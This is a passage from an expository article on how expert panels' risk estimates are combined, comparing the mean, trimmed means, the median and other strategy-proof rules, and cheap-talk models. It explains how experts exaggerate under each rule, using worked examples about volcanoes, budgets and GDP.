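| Beliefs | Reports | Honest mean | Panel figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 40% | 0 and 80% | 22.5% | 40% |
| 10% and 70% | 0 and 100% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% and 90% | 20% and 100% | 75% | 60% |

In each row, the panel figure is the median of three numbers: the two members' beliefs and 50%. Theorists call a number like this 50% a *phantom vote* because it works like the vote of a third member who doesn't exist. Designers of voting rules sometimes add phantom votes on purpose, but here one results from the two members' opposed exaggerations.

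Chambers and colleagues prove that, with n members and two possible outcomes, the equilibrium average is the median of the n beliefs and n − 1 phantom votes, set at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. The phantom votes are the averages that result when some members report 100% and the rest report zero. The proof treats the reports as racetrack bets by people who each have the same amount to stake. Those who think the catastrophe is more likely than the odds imply bet everything on it, and those who think it less likely bet everything against it.

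On the panel of five, the beliefs and phantom votes in order are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so the median is 20%. The experts report 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%, which raises the budget from $116 million to $200 million, although four of the five put the risk at 10% or less.

The four less alarmed experts lose this contest because they have little room to lower their reports. Going from their beliefs to zero takes only 18 points off the total, while the 40% expert can add 60. This imbalance is generally present when experts estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. If every belief on the panel is below 1/n, the formula always gives the highest one. For example, if the most worried of the five believed 15% instead of 40%, that expert would report 75% and the mean would be exactly 15%, even if the other four agreed on 5%. For small enough risks, then, a mean of strategic reports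 gives the same figure as the highest-report rule. A larger panel gives some protection under averaging, unlike under the highest-report rule. One alarmed expert among fifty can't push the mean above 2% if the other 49 all believe less than 2%.

The scale matters more here than in the volcano model, because the disagreements are large enough that everyone reports the lowest or highest value allowed. If the form's designer capped answers at 50%, the reports would be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50%, and the panel figure would fall from 20% to 10%, halving the budget.

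Polarised reports don't prove polarised beliefs. Experts who believe 18%, 19%, 19%, 19% and 21% would also report four zeros and a 100%. From those reports, a decision maker who understands the game can infer only that four experts believe 20% or less and one believes 20% or more. The model leaves out some things that would restrain real experts, such as the embarrassment of having called a catastrophe certain, and few panelists can know their colleagues' private beliefs precisely, so four zeros and a 100% is best read as the limit towards which the incentives push.

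With only two outcomes, no other figure would suit all the experts better than the one their strategic reports produce. With three, another can. Suppose a volcano may stay quiet, erupt mildly or erupt violently. One expert gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other gives 0, 1/2 and 1/2. In equilibrium, each expert shifts weight from the mild eruption, on which they agree, to the outcome that only that expert considers possible, and the panel's probabilities are 1/3 each. Both would have preferred the 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 that honest reports would have produced.

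### Unequal weights and unknown targets

Panels often give some members more weight than others. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers any weighted sum of the reports, with or without a fixed number added. It assumes that each expert wants to minimise the squared distance between the panel figure and a target.

They show that this contest has a *potential function*, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as an expert's own loss when that expert changes a report. For reports on one scale, it is the square of the panel figure, minus twice the sum of each expert's weight × target × report. So although the experts want different things, each of them lowers the same quantity by improving their own position. Every local minimum of this quantity is also a global minimum, and these minima are the equilibria.

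Experts who take turns revising their reports can therefore reach an equilibrium without knowing each other's targets. They only need to see the latest reports, which a panel with several rounds may show them. Suppose the five experts start from their honest reports and revise in order, from the least to the most alarmed. The first three drop to zero, which brings the mean to exactly 10%, so the 10% expert stays at 10%. The 40% expert then jumps to 100%, which raises the mean to 22%. In the second round the 10% expert drops to zero, and the mean settles at 20%.

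Li and colleagues' main theorem holds for any positive weights. If all the targets differ, at most one expert reports anything short of the limit, and any such expert gets exactly the average they want. As with the seismologist and the chemist, an expert with room left to move will keep adjusting their report until the average reaches their target, and the average can't equal two different targets at once.

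Changing the weights changes who that expert is. Suppose the decision maker distrusts the 40% expert, cuts this expert's weight from 20% to 5%, and divides the rest equally. The 40% expert still reports 100%, which now contributes only 5 points, and the first three experts still report zero. The 10% expert, who was understating before, now overstates, reporting about 21% to bring the panel figure to exactly 10%. The new weights lower the panel figure without making any expert's report more honest.

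For experts who don't know their colleagues' targets, Li and colleagues assume that each knows the distribution from which every other target comes. An expert's best report then rises by 1 divided by the expert's weight for each extra point of target, until it hits a limit. On a panel of five equally weighted experts, each extra point of target adds five points to the report. If targets are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, an expert on this panel reports zero for any target up to 40%, 100% for any target from 60% upwards, and an intermediate value only for targets between 40% and 60%.

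Applied to the panel of five, this leads all five experts to report zero, including the 40% expert, who expects the others' reports to average 50% and tries to pull the mean down. The panel figure is then zero, which none of them believes. Expecting such high targets would be strange on a panel about a rare catastrophe, but the example shows that the direction in which experts exaggerate can depend on what they expect of their colleagues. Li and colleagues also consider an expert who wants the figure to be as high as possible. That expert doesn't have to guess what the others will report, because 100% is the best report whatever they do.

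### The case for keeping the mean

Organisations still average estimates despite these problems, and Li and colleagues think many do so knowingly. The mean takes account of the size of differences between estimates. If the 40% expert finds reassuring evidence and honestly revises to 20%, the mean falls from 11.6% to 7.6%, while the median stays at 5%. A policymaker may also want outliers to influence the result, even if that allows some cheating. The mean is also easier to explain than a median that includes invisible voters.

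Averaging is also accurate when experts are honest. If five experts make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, compared with about 2.1 for their median. This advantage is modest and depends on extreme errors being rare, because one very large mistake, even an honest one, harms the mean far more than the median. Li and colleagues cite reviews of economic forecasting in which simple averages often beat more elaborate methods.

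The models above set the cost of lying at zero. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *From Means to Medians*, studies financial benchmarks, where one manipulator pays to distort many prices, and asks which formula makes a given shift most expensive. The answer depends on how the cost rises with the size of the distortion. For example, suppose a lobbyist wants to move a panel of five from a unanimous 10% to 12%, and each expert's price is the square of the distortion in points, because small distortions go unnoticed while large ones ruin a reputation. Under the mean, the cheapest plan is to move all five experts by 2 points, at a cost of 5 × 4 = 20. Under the median, moving three experts by 2 points is enough, at a cost of 3 × 4 = 12, so the mean is harder to manipulate in this case.

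If each expert instead charges a flat fee, however large the lie, the lobbyist needs to bribe one expert under the mean (who reports 20%) and three under the median. Hernando-Veciana proves more generally that the mean is hardest to manipulate when there are no flat costs and large distortions cost disproportionately more, and that the median is hardest to manipulate when only flat costs matter. When both kinds of cost are present, a compromise that discards some extreme prices can be best. His model has a single manipulator, so it doesn't cover experts who try to move the result in opposite directions. Still, it suggests that the mean is a better choice for panels whose members have to defend their numbers in public than for anonymous panels.

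### What trimming repairs

That compromise is the *trimmed mean*, which drops an equal number of reports from the top and the bottom and averages the rest. For the panel of five, dropping one from each end leaves 2%, 5% and 10%, which average 5.7%. If the others are honest, the 40% expert can no longer raise the figure by reporting 100%, so trimming stops the crudest kind of exaggeration.

But an expert whose report is discarded can still affect the result. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, point out that an inflated top score keeps the second-highest score in the average. Suppose the 5% expert wants more caution and reports 50%. The rule then deletes the 1% and 50% reports and keeps the 40% report, which it would otherwise have deleted. The trimmed mean of 2%, 10% and 40% is 17.3%, about three times the result with honest reports.

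*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) analyses what happens when every expert reports strategically. Nash equilibrium doesn't narrow down the outcome, because once a rule trims at all, any figure can be an equilibrium. If all five experts report 70%, the rule discards the report of anyone who departs from it, so no one gains by changing only their own report, even if all of them want 5%. Louis and colleagues therefore look for sets of reports where no *group* of experts could all gain by changing their reports together. Each trimmed mean has only one such outcome, which is again a median of the targets and some phantom votes. With five experts, dropping one report from each end moves the phantom votes from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

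The table applies their result to the five experts, with each target equal to the belief.

| Rule | Honest figure | Strategic reports | Strategic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100% | 20% |
| Trimmed mean (one from each end) | 5.7% | 0, 0, 0, 30%, 100% | 10% |
| Median | 5% | honest reports will do | 5% |

Trimming halves the strategic figure but barely changes the reports. The 40% expert still claims certainty, three experts still claim impossibility, and the 10% expert triples their estimate. Louis and colleagues prove that, with an odd number of experts, all but at most one report an endpoint of the scale for every degree of trimming short of the median. More trimming does move the outcome towards the middle expert's target and away from the midpoint of the scale.

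They see this as a reason for caution, since an organisation that trims to get moderate results may get more extreme ones, and they suggest that it may do better not to trim at all. That advice suits a committee for which the midpoint is a sensible compromise. On a panel about a rare catastrophe, however, the midpoint is a 50% chance of disaster, and a rule that keeps the estimate away from it probably helps the decision maker.

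The theory also ignores reputation, which Krumer and colleagues suggest may restrain exaggeration. When the published results mark the deleted scores, a judge who wants to look impartial has a reason to avoid having a score deleted. They found that freestyle skiing judges' favouritism towards compatriots mostly disappeared after the sport began trimming, so trimming may encourage honesty for reasons that have little to do with the arithmetic.

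## The median and other rules that cannot be gamed by a single expert

In a letter to *Nature*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) proposed that juries use the median to estimate damages and that councils use it to decide how much money to grant, because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. On the panel of five (1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%), three experts think any figure above 5% is too high, and three think any figure below 5% is too low. Galton also objected that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness," as Karl Pearson quotes him in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of his biography of Galton. If the 40% expert reports 100% instead, the mean roughly doubles, but the median stays at 5%.

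Galton's evidence supports the median less well than his argument does. Visitors to a livestock show near Plymouth guessed how much an ox would weigh once a butcher had dressed it. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) went back to Galton's worksheets and corrected some slips. The dressed ox weighed 1,197 pounds. The mean of the 787 guesses was also 1,197, and the median was 1,208. Trimming the extreme guesses would have moved the mean towards the median and away from the truth. But the visitors were competing for accuracy prizes and didn't care what the ox weighed, so the competition shows how well each rule summarises honest guesses, whereas members of a jury or a council often want a particular sum.

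### Why one misreport cannot help

If the other four reports on a panel of five are fixed, any one expert can move the median only between the second-lowest and third-lowest of those four. A report within that range becomes the median. A lower report makes the median the second-lowest of the four, and a higher one makes it the third-lowest. An expert who reports their target gets the figure in that range closest to it, so no other report can do better.

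The table assumes that each expert's target equals their belief.

| Expert | Other four reports | Figures within reach | Result of an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 5% to 10% | 5% |
| 2% | 1%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 5% to 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 1%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 2% to 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% | 2% to 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% | 2% to 5% | 5% |

The 40% expert can lower the figure to 2% but can't raise it above 5%. The argument holds whatever the other four experts report, honestly or not, so experts don't need to guess what their colleagues will do.

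The median doesn't guarantee that everyone will be honest. The expert whose true estimate is 40% gains nothing by reporting 100%, but loses nothing either. An expert who expects newspapers to print the individual reports might exaggerate to influence readers.

When a panel has an even number of experts, the usual practice is to average the two middle reports, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a sixth expert joins who believes 20%. The two middle reports are now 5% and 10%, so the panel figure is 7.5%. The expert who believes 10% can raise it to exactly 10% by reporting 15%. Dietrich and List give alternatives, such as always taking the lower of the two middle reports or choosing between them at random. Both keep the panel strategy-proof, but always taking the lower one favours small estimates. On this panel, it would give a budget of $50 million, while taking the higher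 one would give $100 million.

Galton's shortcut for finding the median can also be gamed. In 1899 he suggested that a committee fix two sums and count, by three shows of hands, how many members want less than the smaller sum, something in between, or more than the larger. He then calculated the median from these counts by assuming that opinions follow a normal distribution. A member who wants a sum in the middle band, but below the likely result, can lower the result by voting for the bottom band.

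### Phantom votes and the full list of strategy-proof rules

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out every rule that has this protection, provided that experts have single-peaked preferences and each submits one figure. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, restate his theorem. A rule that treats n experts alike is strategy-proof exactly when there are n + 1 fixed numbers, α₀ ≤ α₁ ≤ … ≤ αₙ, such that

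panel figure = median(r₁, …, rₙ, α₀, …, αₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the reports. The fixed numbers are phantom votes, which here the designer picks in advance. If the rule must also adopt any figure on which all the experts agree, the lowest phantom has to be zero and the highest 100%. Those two cancel out, which leaves four phantoms for a panel of five.

Any rule of this form is strategy-proof because, with everything else fixed, one report can move a median only within a range. Showing that no other rule is strategy-proof is harder. Suppose an expert reports 5% and the panel figure is 12%. Changing the report to zero must leave the figure at 12%. If the change lowered the figure, some expert with a target of 5% would gain by reporting zero. If the change raised it, an expert with a target of zero would gain by reporting 5%. By the same reasoning, any report above the panel figure could become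 100% without affecting the result. The panel figures when every report is either zero or 100% therefore determine the whole rule. Because the experts count equally, only the number of them reporting 100% matters. That number ranges from 0 to n, and the n + 1 resulting panel figures are the phantoms.

Different phantoms give very different rules. With honest reports from the panel of five, the results are as follows.

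| Four phantoms | Rule | Panel figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Minimum | 1% |
| 0, 0, 0, 100% | Second-lowest report | 2% |
| 0, 0, 100%, 100% | Median | 5% |
| 0, 100%, 100%, 100% | Second-highest report | 10% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | Maximum | 40% |
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | Uniform median | 20% |
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | Default of 3% | 3% |

The last rule keeps the panel figure at 3% unless all five experts think the risk is higher, or all five think it is lower. The uniform median gives 20%, as the mean did once everyone had exaggerated, but the experts can produce that result by reporting their targets. Jennings and colleagues prove that if the experts' targets are equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, the uniform median has the smallest expected squared distance from them of any strategy-proof rule. For a rare catastrophe, most targets will be near the bottom of the scale,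 so phantoms at 20% and above seem a poor choice.

The maximum and the minimum are on Moulin's list along with the median, so strategy-proofness alone gives no reason to prefer the median to a worst-case rule. The better reason is that pushing the median to an extreme in either direction takes a majority of the panel. Raising the panel figure to 90% takes one expert under the maximum, three under the median and all five under the minimum. Lowering it to zero takes one expert under the minimum, three under the median and all five under the maximum.

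More generally, if the rule picks the kth-lowest of n reports, n − k + 1 experts can raise the figure as far as they like, and k experts can lower it as far as they like. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so a designer who makes the figure harder to inflate also makes it easier to deflate. On a panel with an odd number of members, the median is equally hard to inflate and deflate.

Rules that pick a report by rank are also called *quantile rules*. In Dietrich and List's definition, the rule with parameter p takes the report at position pn from the bottom, rounded up, on a panel of n experts. A cautious decision maker could set p at 0.9 and act on a figure that at most a tenth of the experts consider too low. On a panel of fifty, this is the 45th report, and it takes six experts to inflate it. On a panel of five, however, 0.9 × 5 rounds up to 5, so the rule takes the highest report, which one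 expert can inflate. A cautious rule that one person can't control therefore requires a reasonably large panel.

### From single numbers to full distributions

Officials near a volcano may need to know more than one probability. Suppose three volcanologists divide 100% among three outcomes.

| | Quiet | Mild eruption | Violent eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Ben | 70% | 20% | 10% |
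| Carla | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Median of each column | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The medians add up to only 90%, so they don't form a probability distribution. Laraki and Varloot avoid this by working with thresholds. The three experts put the chance of *at least* a mild eruption at 10%, 30% and 60%, and the chance of a violent one at 5%, 10% and 50%. A rule combines the figures at each threshold, and the differences between the results give the probability of each outcome.

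Laraki and Varloot call a rule *level-strategyproof* if, at every threshold, no expert can misreport to bring the panel's probability that the outcome crosses it closer to the one they want. This suits decisions such as evacuating a town if the chance of an eruption above a certain strength exceeds 20%. Because the guarantee covers every threshold, it holds even if the officials haven't chosen one when the experts report, or if the experts don't know which one they chose. Laraki and Varloot show that these rules apply Moulin's formula at each threshold, with phantoms that may change between thresholds.

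Their two main methods use different phantoms. The *middlemost-cumulative* takes the plain median at each threshold, which gives 30% and 10% here. The *proportional-cumulative* adds evenly spaced phantoms, at 33% and 67% for three experts, and gives 33% at both thresholds.

| | Quiet | Mild eruption | Violent eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlemost-cumulative | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Proportional-cumulative | 67% | 0% | 33% |

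With a threshold of 20%, the officials evacuate under the proportional method but not under the middlemost one, which reproduces Ben's report. The middlemost method always reproduces one expert's report when the experts rank in the same order of worry at every threshold, and Laraki and Varloot consider this its main drawback. If two experts were certain of a mild eruption and the third of a violent one, the middlemost method would put the chance of a violent eruption at zero and the proportional method at one third. This is a strong argument for using the proportional method for catastrophes.

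The proportional method also produces an odd result, giving a mild eruption zero probability although all three experts think one is possible. Laraki and Varloot don't consider this a problem as long as the decision depends only on thresholds, but it could mislead someone who has to plan specifically for mild eruptions.

Experts who care about one outcome in the middle of the scale can also manipulate these rules. Suppose Ana cares only about getting the panel's chance of a mild eruption to 5%. Under the middlemost method, she can report 70% for no eruption, 5% for a mild one and 25% for a violent one. That raises the panel's chance of a violent eruption to 25% and leaves its chance of at least a mild eruption at 30%, so the chance of a mild eruption falls to 5%. Laraki and Varloot prove that, with four or more outcomes, if a rule always accepts what all the experts consider certain, only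 a dictatorship can prevent manipulation both by experts who care about thresholds and by those who add up the errors for each outcome.

Some panels report ranges instead of distributions. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, shows that a strategy-proof rule which treats experts alike has to combine the lower ends and the upper ends separately. If the rule must also shift the panel's range by the same amount when everyone shifts theirs, it has to select each end by rank, so averaging the ends is not strategy-proof. Three experts who report 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 get a median range of 2 to 5, although none of them gave it. The widest range such a rule can give runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, which here is 1 to 6.

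### Linked questions

Risk panels often estimate several quantities that depend on one another, such as the probability of a disaster, the damage it would do and the expected loss. Dietrich and List use an economic example in which gross domestic product equals output per worker times the number of workers.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
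| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Mean | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

The panel's median figures are inconsistent with one another, even though each expert's own figures are consistent. The median output and workforce imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP is 2,900 billion. The means are also inconsistent, since the mean output and workforce imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, which differs from the mean GDP.

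Dietrich and List say that an expert can *manipulate* the panel's answer to a question if that answer differs from the expert's own when the expert reports honestly, and some false report, on this question or another, would move it in the direction of the expert's own. The definition considers only the direction of the move, so a lie that pushes the panel's answer past the expert's own still counts.

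They prove that preventing manipulation has a price. A rule that nobody can manipulate has to settle each question using only the reports on that question. Otherwise an expert could sometimes change the answer on GDP by lying about the workforce. But a rule that treats the questions separately can't ensure that the answers fit together. The theorem applies whenever three or more answers can clash jointly although any smaller group of them is compatible, as with output, workforce and GDP. In such cases, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

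- it accepts any consistent set of reports from each expert;
- it always gives consistent answers;
- it treats the experts alike;
- if the panel splits into two camps, each united behind one full set of answers, the winner depends on who is in each camp and not on which answers they support;
- nobody can manipulate it.

The panel can keep its answers consistent by taking medians only for the basic quantities and calculating the rest. It would then adopt 106,000 euros of output per worker and 26 million workers, and multiply them to get a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. No expert can pull either median closer to their own estimate by misreporting it, but an expert can still manipulate GDP. Expert 1, who believes GDP will be 2,900 billion, can get almost exactly that by reporting 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million. The choice of basic quantities also affects the results. If the panel started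 from the medians for GDP and workforce, output per worker would be about 111,500 euros instead of 106,000. Dietrich and List warn that in a system like the climate it may be unclear which quantities are basic.

The conflict disappears if the experts rank in the same order on every question, for example if whoever gives a higher probability also gives a higher damage estimate. The same expert is then in the middle every time, so the medians are that expert's own consistent answers. The economists above don't fit this pattern because Expert 2 gives the highest figure for the workforce and the lowest for output per worker.

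### How well the median finds the truth

A rule can be hard to manipulate and still give wrong answers. For example, a rule that always returns the same number, whatever the experts report, is strategy-proof. Dietrich and List also ask when the median is likely to be correct. In their simplest case, the experts' errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and each expert is less than 50% likely to underestimate the truth and less than 50% likely to overestimate it. A larger panel's median is then at least as likely to be exactly right as a smaller one's, and the probability approaches 100% as the panel grows.

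The median can be accurate even when individual experts usually aren't. Suppose each expert answers on a rounded scale and is too low 48% of the time, too high 48% of the time and exactly right 4% of the time. The median is exactly right about 7% of the time with five experts, 31% with 101 and 79% with 1,001.

Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, mainly because experts share evidence and misleading evidence can fool most of them at once. They prove a weaker result, which assumes only that experts are more likely to be in a favourable situation than in an equally unfavourable one. Larger panels still do at least as well as smaller ones, but their reliability has a ceiling. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a faulty instrument leads most volcanologists to overestimate the danger, even a very large panel will be wrong about one time in ten.

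### Biased targets, coalitions and lone experts

Under the median rule, experts still report their targets, not their beliefs. If the 5% expert has a target of 15%, reporting it raises the panel figure from 5% to 10%, the next-highest report, and doubles the budget. If all five experts want three times the caution that their beliefs would justify, they report 3%, 6%, 15%, 30% and 100%. The median is then 15%, which is three times too high, even though the rule has worked as it should under Moulin's theorem.

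If the decision maker knows about a bias that the experts share, a different quantile can offset it. On the panel that triples everything, the second-lowest report is 6%, close to the honest median of 5%. Dietrich and List cite a 2025 theorem by Kilinc that makes this idea precise for large panels. For example, suppose each expert is too high 70% of the time, exactly right 10% of the time and too low 20% of the time. About 20% of the reports will be below the true value and about 30% at or below it, so the 0.25 quantile will equal the true value on a large enough panel.

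This correction is harder for experts to undo than dividing the median by three. If the officials did that, each expert would do best to report three times their target, which would cancel out the division. Under any quantile rule, each expert still does best to report their target, so announcing the new quantile doesn't change the reports. But the officials have to know how large the bias is, and the experts all have to share it. If the officials choose the second-lowest report and the experts turn out to be honest, the panel figure is 2% and the budget is less than half what the median would give.

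A coalition of any three of the five experts can set the median by agreeing on a number, but its members won't usually want the same one. Raising the median above 5% takes three reports above 5%, and only two experts want a higher figure, so at least one of the others would have to help produce a result they like less. Kivinen and Tumennasan (2025) note in *Robust Median Voter Rules* that the median and its phantom-vote relatives are group strategy-proof for this reason, meaning that no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members.

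They also find an exception, for experts who are uncertain about one another and can make binding agreements. Suppose that on a panel of three, one expert wants 5% and another wants 15%. The first expects the third member to report 100%, which would make the median 15%. The second expects the third member to report zero, which would make it 5%. Both would rather agree to report 10% instead of their own targets, because two reports of 10% guarantee a median of 10% whatever the third member does.

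A lobbyist can also get around this protection by bribing members to accept a result they dislike. In his work on manipulating financial benchmarks, Hernando-Veciana finds that the median does not need to weight prices differently, even when the fixed costs of distorting them vary. By analogy, a committee that uses the median may not need to give less weight to members who are cheaper to bribe.

The median's resistance to cranks is a disadvantage when an apparent crank is right. Suppose only the 40% expert has seen last night's gas readings, and they are alarming. The panel figure is 5% whether this expert reports 40% or 99%. As Galton pointed out, removing any one value shifts the median by only half a place, and this is true of the best-informed value too. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* likewise criticises democratic methods in general for favouring widely shared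 information over specialised knowledge. The lone expert's best hope is to persuade colleagues before they report. Convincing the 5% expert to say 40% would raise the median to 10%, and convincing one more of the less worried experts would raise it to 40%.

### When the mean makes better use of information

Suppose that nobody is biased in the volcano model of Rausser and colleagues, where the correct danger score is the mean of the five experts' readings. If the readings are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, the correct score is 42, and all five experts would want the officials to act on it if they could see one another's readings. Honest reports give 42 if the officials take the mean, but 30 if they take the median.

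Honest readings aren't even the best reports under the median. As under the highest-report rule, experts who just want the correct figure should allow for the fact that a report matters only when it decides the outcome, which here means when it is in the middle. Suppose readings are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. An expert whose reading x is in the middle should expect the two lower readings to average x/2 and the two higher ones to average (100 + x)/2. The expected overall average is then

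(x + 2 × x/2 + 2 × (100 + x)/2) / 5 = 0.6x + 20.

If everybody reports this way, the reports are 26, 32, 38, 56 and 74. The median is 38, which is better than 30 but still short of the 42 that the mean gives without any calculation.

Members of real panels usually have both shared and private aims. Grüner and Kiel (2001), in *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations*, model members whose private information bears mainly on their own targets but also on everyone else's. They compare the mean and the median as this overlap varies, and one of their applications is the council of the European Central Bank. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, finds that when private information is uniformly distributed, the mean serves the group better than the median for any number of members and any degree of overlap. His result assumes that a designer sets the best possible limits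 on what members may report. The uniform distribution is also a poor fit for estimates of rare catastrophes, which tend to cluster near zero.

The choice between the median and the mean therefore depends partly on why the experts disagree. If each has seen different evidence, the median discards some that the mean would use. If they have all seen the same evidence and differ in judgment or aims, as in the model of Chambers and colleagues, learning the others' figures wouldn't change anyone's target, and the median still protects against exaggeration. A panel can move towards this second case by discussing the evidence before anyone reports. Once the volcanologists have exchanged their readings, any remaining differences are more likely to come from judgment or aims.

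## Cheap talk: advice that the decision maker can discount

Every report counts at face value under a fixed rule, but an official who consults experts informally can discount what they say. If a consultant for a builder of flood barriers puts the risk of a flood at 60%, the official may treat it as 40%. Economists call advice *cheap talk* when it is free to give, impossible to check and not binding on anyone. They study how much an official can learn from it when everyone knows the adviser's bias.

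Many organisations keep fixed rules even when they have good reason to discount experts' reports. Rausser and colleagues mention LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that was the trimmed mean of banks' estimates. Banks had paid large settlements over charges of manipulating it, yet the reform proposals of the time included no procedure for inferring what the banks knew from the figures they submitted. A board whose members disagree would also struggle to agree on how much to subtract from each expert's report.

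Discounting sounds like an improvement on taking reports at face value. In the standard model, however, it can leave the official worse off.

### Why an official cannot believe precise advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something and an official who has to act on it. Suppose the adviser knows the danger x, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The official wants a level of protection y equal to x and loses (y − x)². The adviser wants slightly more protection and loses (y − x − b)², where the bias b is 0.05. Both know b.

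If the official takes reports at face value, an adviser who sees a danger of 0.30 reports 0.35 and gets the protection they want. An official who expects this subtracts 0.05. The adviser then has to add 0.10, so the official should subtract 0.10, and so on. No amount of inflation leaves both content, because the adviser always wants the official to think the danger is 0.05 higher than it is.

Vague advice can be credible even when precise advice would not be. Suppose the adviser uses only three messages, each standing for a range, and the official responds to each message with the middle of its range.

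| Message | True danger | Official's action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

An adviser who sees 0.30 would like protection of 0.35. Saying "medium" leads to protection of 0.30, and the only way to get more is to say "high", which leads to 0.733. That is far more than the adviser wants, so the adviser truthfully says "medium".

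The boundaries between the ranges have to be in exactly the right places. An adviser who sees a danger right at a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the action this adviser wants must lie halfway between the two actions on offer. If aᵢ is a boundary and aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ₊₁ are the ones on either side, this means

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b, or 0.2, wider than the one below it. Four ranges would need widths of at least 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, more than the length of the scale. So with a bias of 0.05, the advice can distinguish at most three ranges. An adviser who wants extra protection is vaguest about the greatest dangers, where the official may most need detail, while one who wants less protection is vaguest about the smallest.

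The next table shows how quickly advice loses value as the bias grows. The typical error is the square root of the official's average squared error.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Typical error with discounted advice | Typical error if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.29 | 0.25 |

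In every row the official would do better to let the adviser decide, which is equivalent to taking a single adviser's reports at face value. But an official can't just decide to accept the reports, because once one arrives the official will be tempted to subtract the bias. Resisting takes some commitment, such as a published formula, and that commitment hurts the official if the adviser turns out to be more biased than expected.

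The adviser doesn't gain from the temptation to lie either. The official's action equals the true danger on average, so the bias never raises the average level of protection. The adviser is also worse off when the official knows less. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 would be better off unable to lie.

Less informative outcomes are also possible. If the official ignores all advice, the adviser loses nothing by talking at random, and if the adviser talks at random, the official is right to ignore it. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the adviser learns the danger, both sides prefer the outcome with the most messages. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) give another reason to expect that outcome. They show that players who keep adjusting to each other reach it in a version of the model where a higher danger never leads to a lower message.

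### A second opinion

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers an official who consults two experts in turn, with the second hearing the first's advice. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If the first expert overstates the case for protection, a second who wants less protection has a reason to correct the overstatement, but one who wants even more does not. A single round of advice never reveals everything the experts know, but an extended debate, in which the first can reply to the second, may do so if their biases are opposed.

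The official seems able to learn even more if the experts report at the same time and both know the exact truth. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, a draft of a paper published in 2002, examines when this works. Suppose both experts want too much protection, and the official always believes the lower report. If one expert tells the truth, the other can't raise the figure the official believes, and lowering it would only leave that expert worse off. Both may as well be honest, in which case the official learns the truth.

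When the experts have opposed biases, the official needs a stranger response to disagreement. Suppose one expert wants 0.05 more protection than the official and the other wants 0.05 less, and they report dangers of 0.45 and 0.40. The official can't tell whether the first overstated or the second understated, but can leave either liar worse off by providing protection of 0.60. If the danger is 0.40, the first expert lied to get 0.45 and ends up 0.15 away from it, when honesty would have left them 0.05 away. If the danger is 0.45, the second expert lied to get 0.40 and ends up 0.20 away instead of 0.05. Battaglini proves that the official can find such responses as long as the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the length of the scale.

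But an official who provides protection of 0.60 must believe the danger is 0.60, although one expert reported 0.40 and the other 0.45. Battaglini finds this implausible and tests it by supposing that each expert has a tiny chance of seeing a wrong, random value without knowing it. Different reports can then result from an honest mistake. If all values are equally likely and both experts are equally prone to error, the official's best estimate is about halfway between the reports. An expert who wants 0.05 more protection can then get it by overstating the danger by 0.10. Truthful reporting therefore fails however small the chance of a mistake, even when the experts are biased in the same direction. If both biases are large, no other way of reporting reveals everything the experts know either.

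Experts biased in the same direction can also mislead the official by agreeing beforehand on what to report. If both report 0.05 too much, the lower report is also 0.05 too high, which is what they want.

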